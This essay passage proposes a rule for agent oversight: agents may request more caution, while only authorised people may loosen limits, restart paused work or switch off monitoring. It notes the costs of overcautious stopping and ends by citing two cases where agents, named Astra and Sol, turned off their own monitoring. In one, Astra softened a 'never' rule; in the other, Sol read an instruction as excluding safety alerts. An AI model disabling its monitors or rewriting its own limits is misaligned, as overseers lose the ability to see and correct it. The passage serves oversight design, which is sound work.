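Any person or agent should be allowed to ask for more caution, but only a person with the authority to do so should be able to allow less. This is better than forbidding agents to direct people, because under a ban the officer would lose the agents' warnings too.

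| Decision | What agents may do | What only people may do |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing work | Pause their own work, and ask for a wider pause | Restart work after a serious alert |
| Limits | Add stricter limits for the agents they delegate to | Loosen or remove a limit |
| Monitoring | Report that a monitor is faulty | Switch it off |
| The officer's time | Request calls and suggest an order | Set the order, refuse requests and pick some accounts at random |
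| Goals | Point out conflicts and recommend changes | Decide what the work is for |

When two instructions conflict, the stricter one holds until a person decides, which gives the agents a rudimentary chain of command. The random calls are the only part of the officer's afternoon that the agents don't help choose, so they can be used to check the agents' ranking. If the random calls turn up as many frauds as the agents' top suggestions, the ranking is not worth following.

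This division has drawbacks. A faulty agent could flood the officer with warnings, and stopping is not always the cautious choice, since a late payment can ruin a small supplier. OpenAI deliberately made its first session monitor conservative and has since had to tune it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The rule about restarting also requires someone with authority to be available whenever the agents are working, including at night.

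But the rule would have dealt with both cases where OpenAI's agents turned off their monitoring. Astra could not have softened "never" to "as appropriate", and Sol would have had to ask the researcher whether "no messages" included safety alerts, which takes a few seconds to answer.
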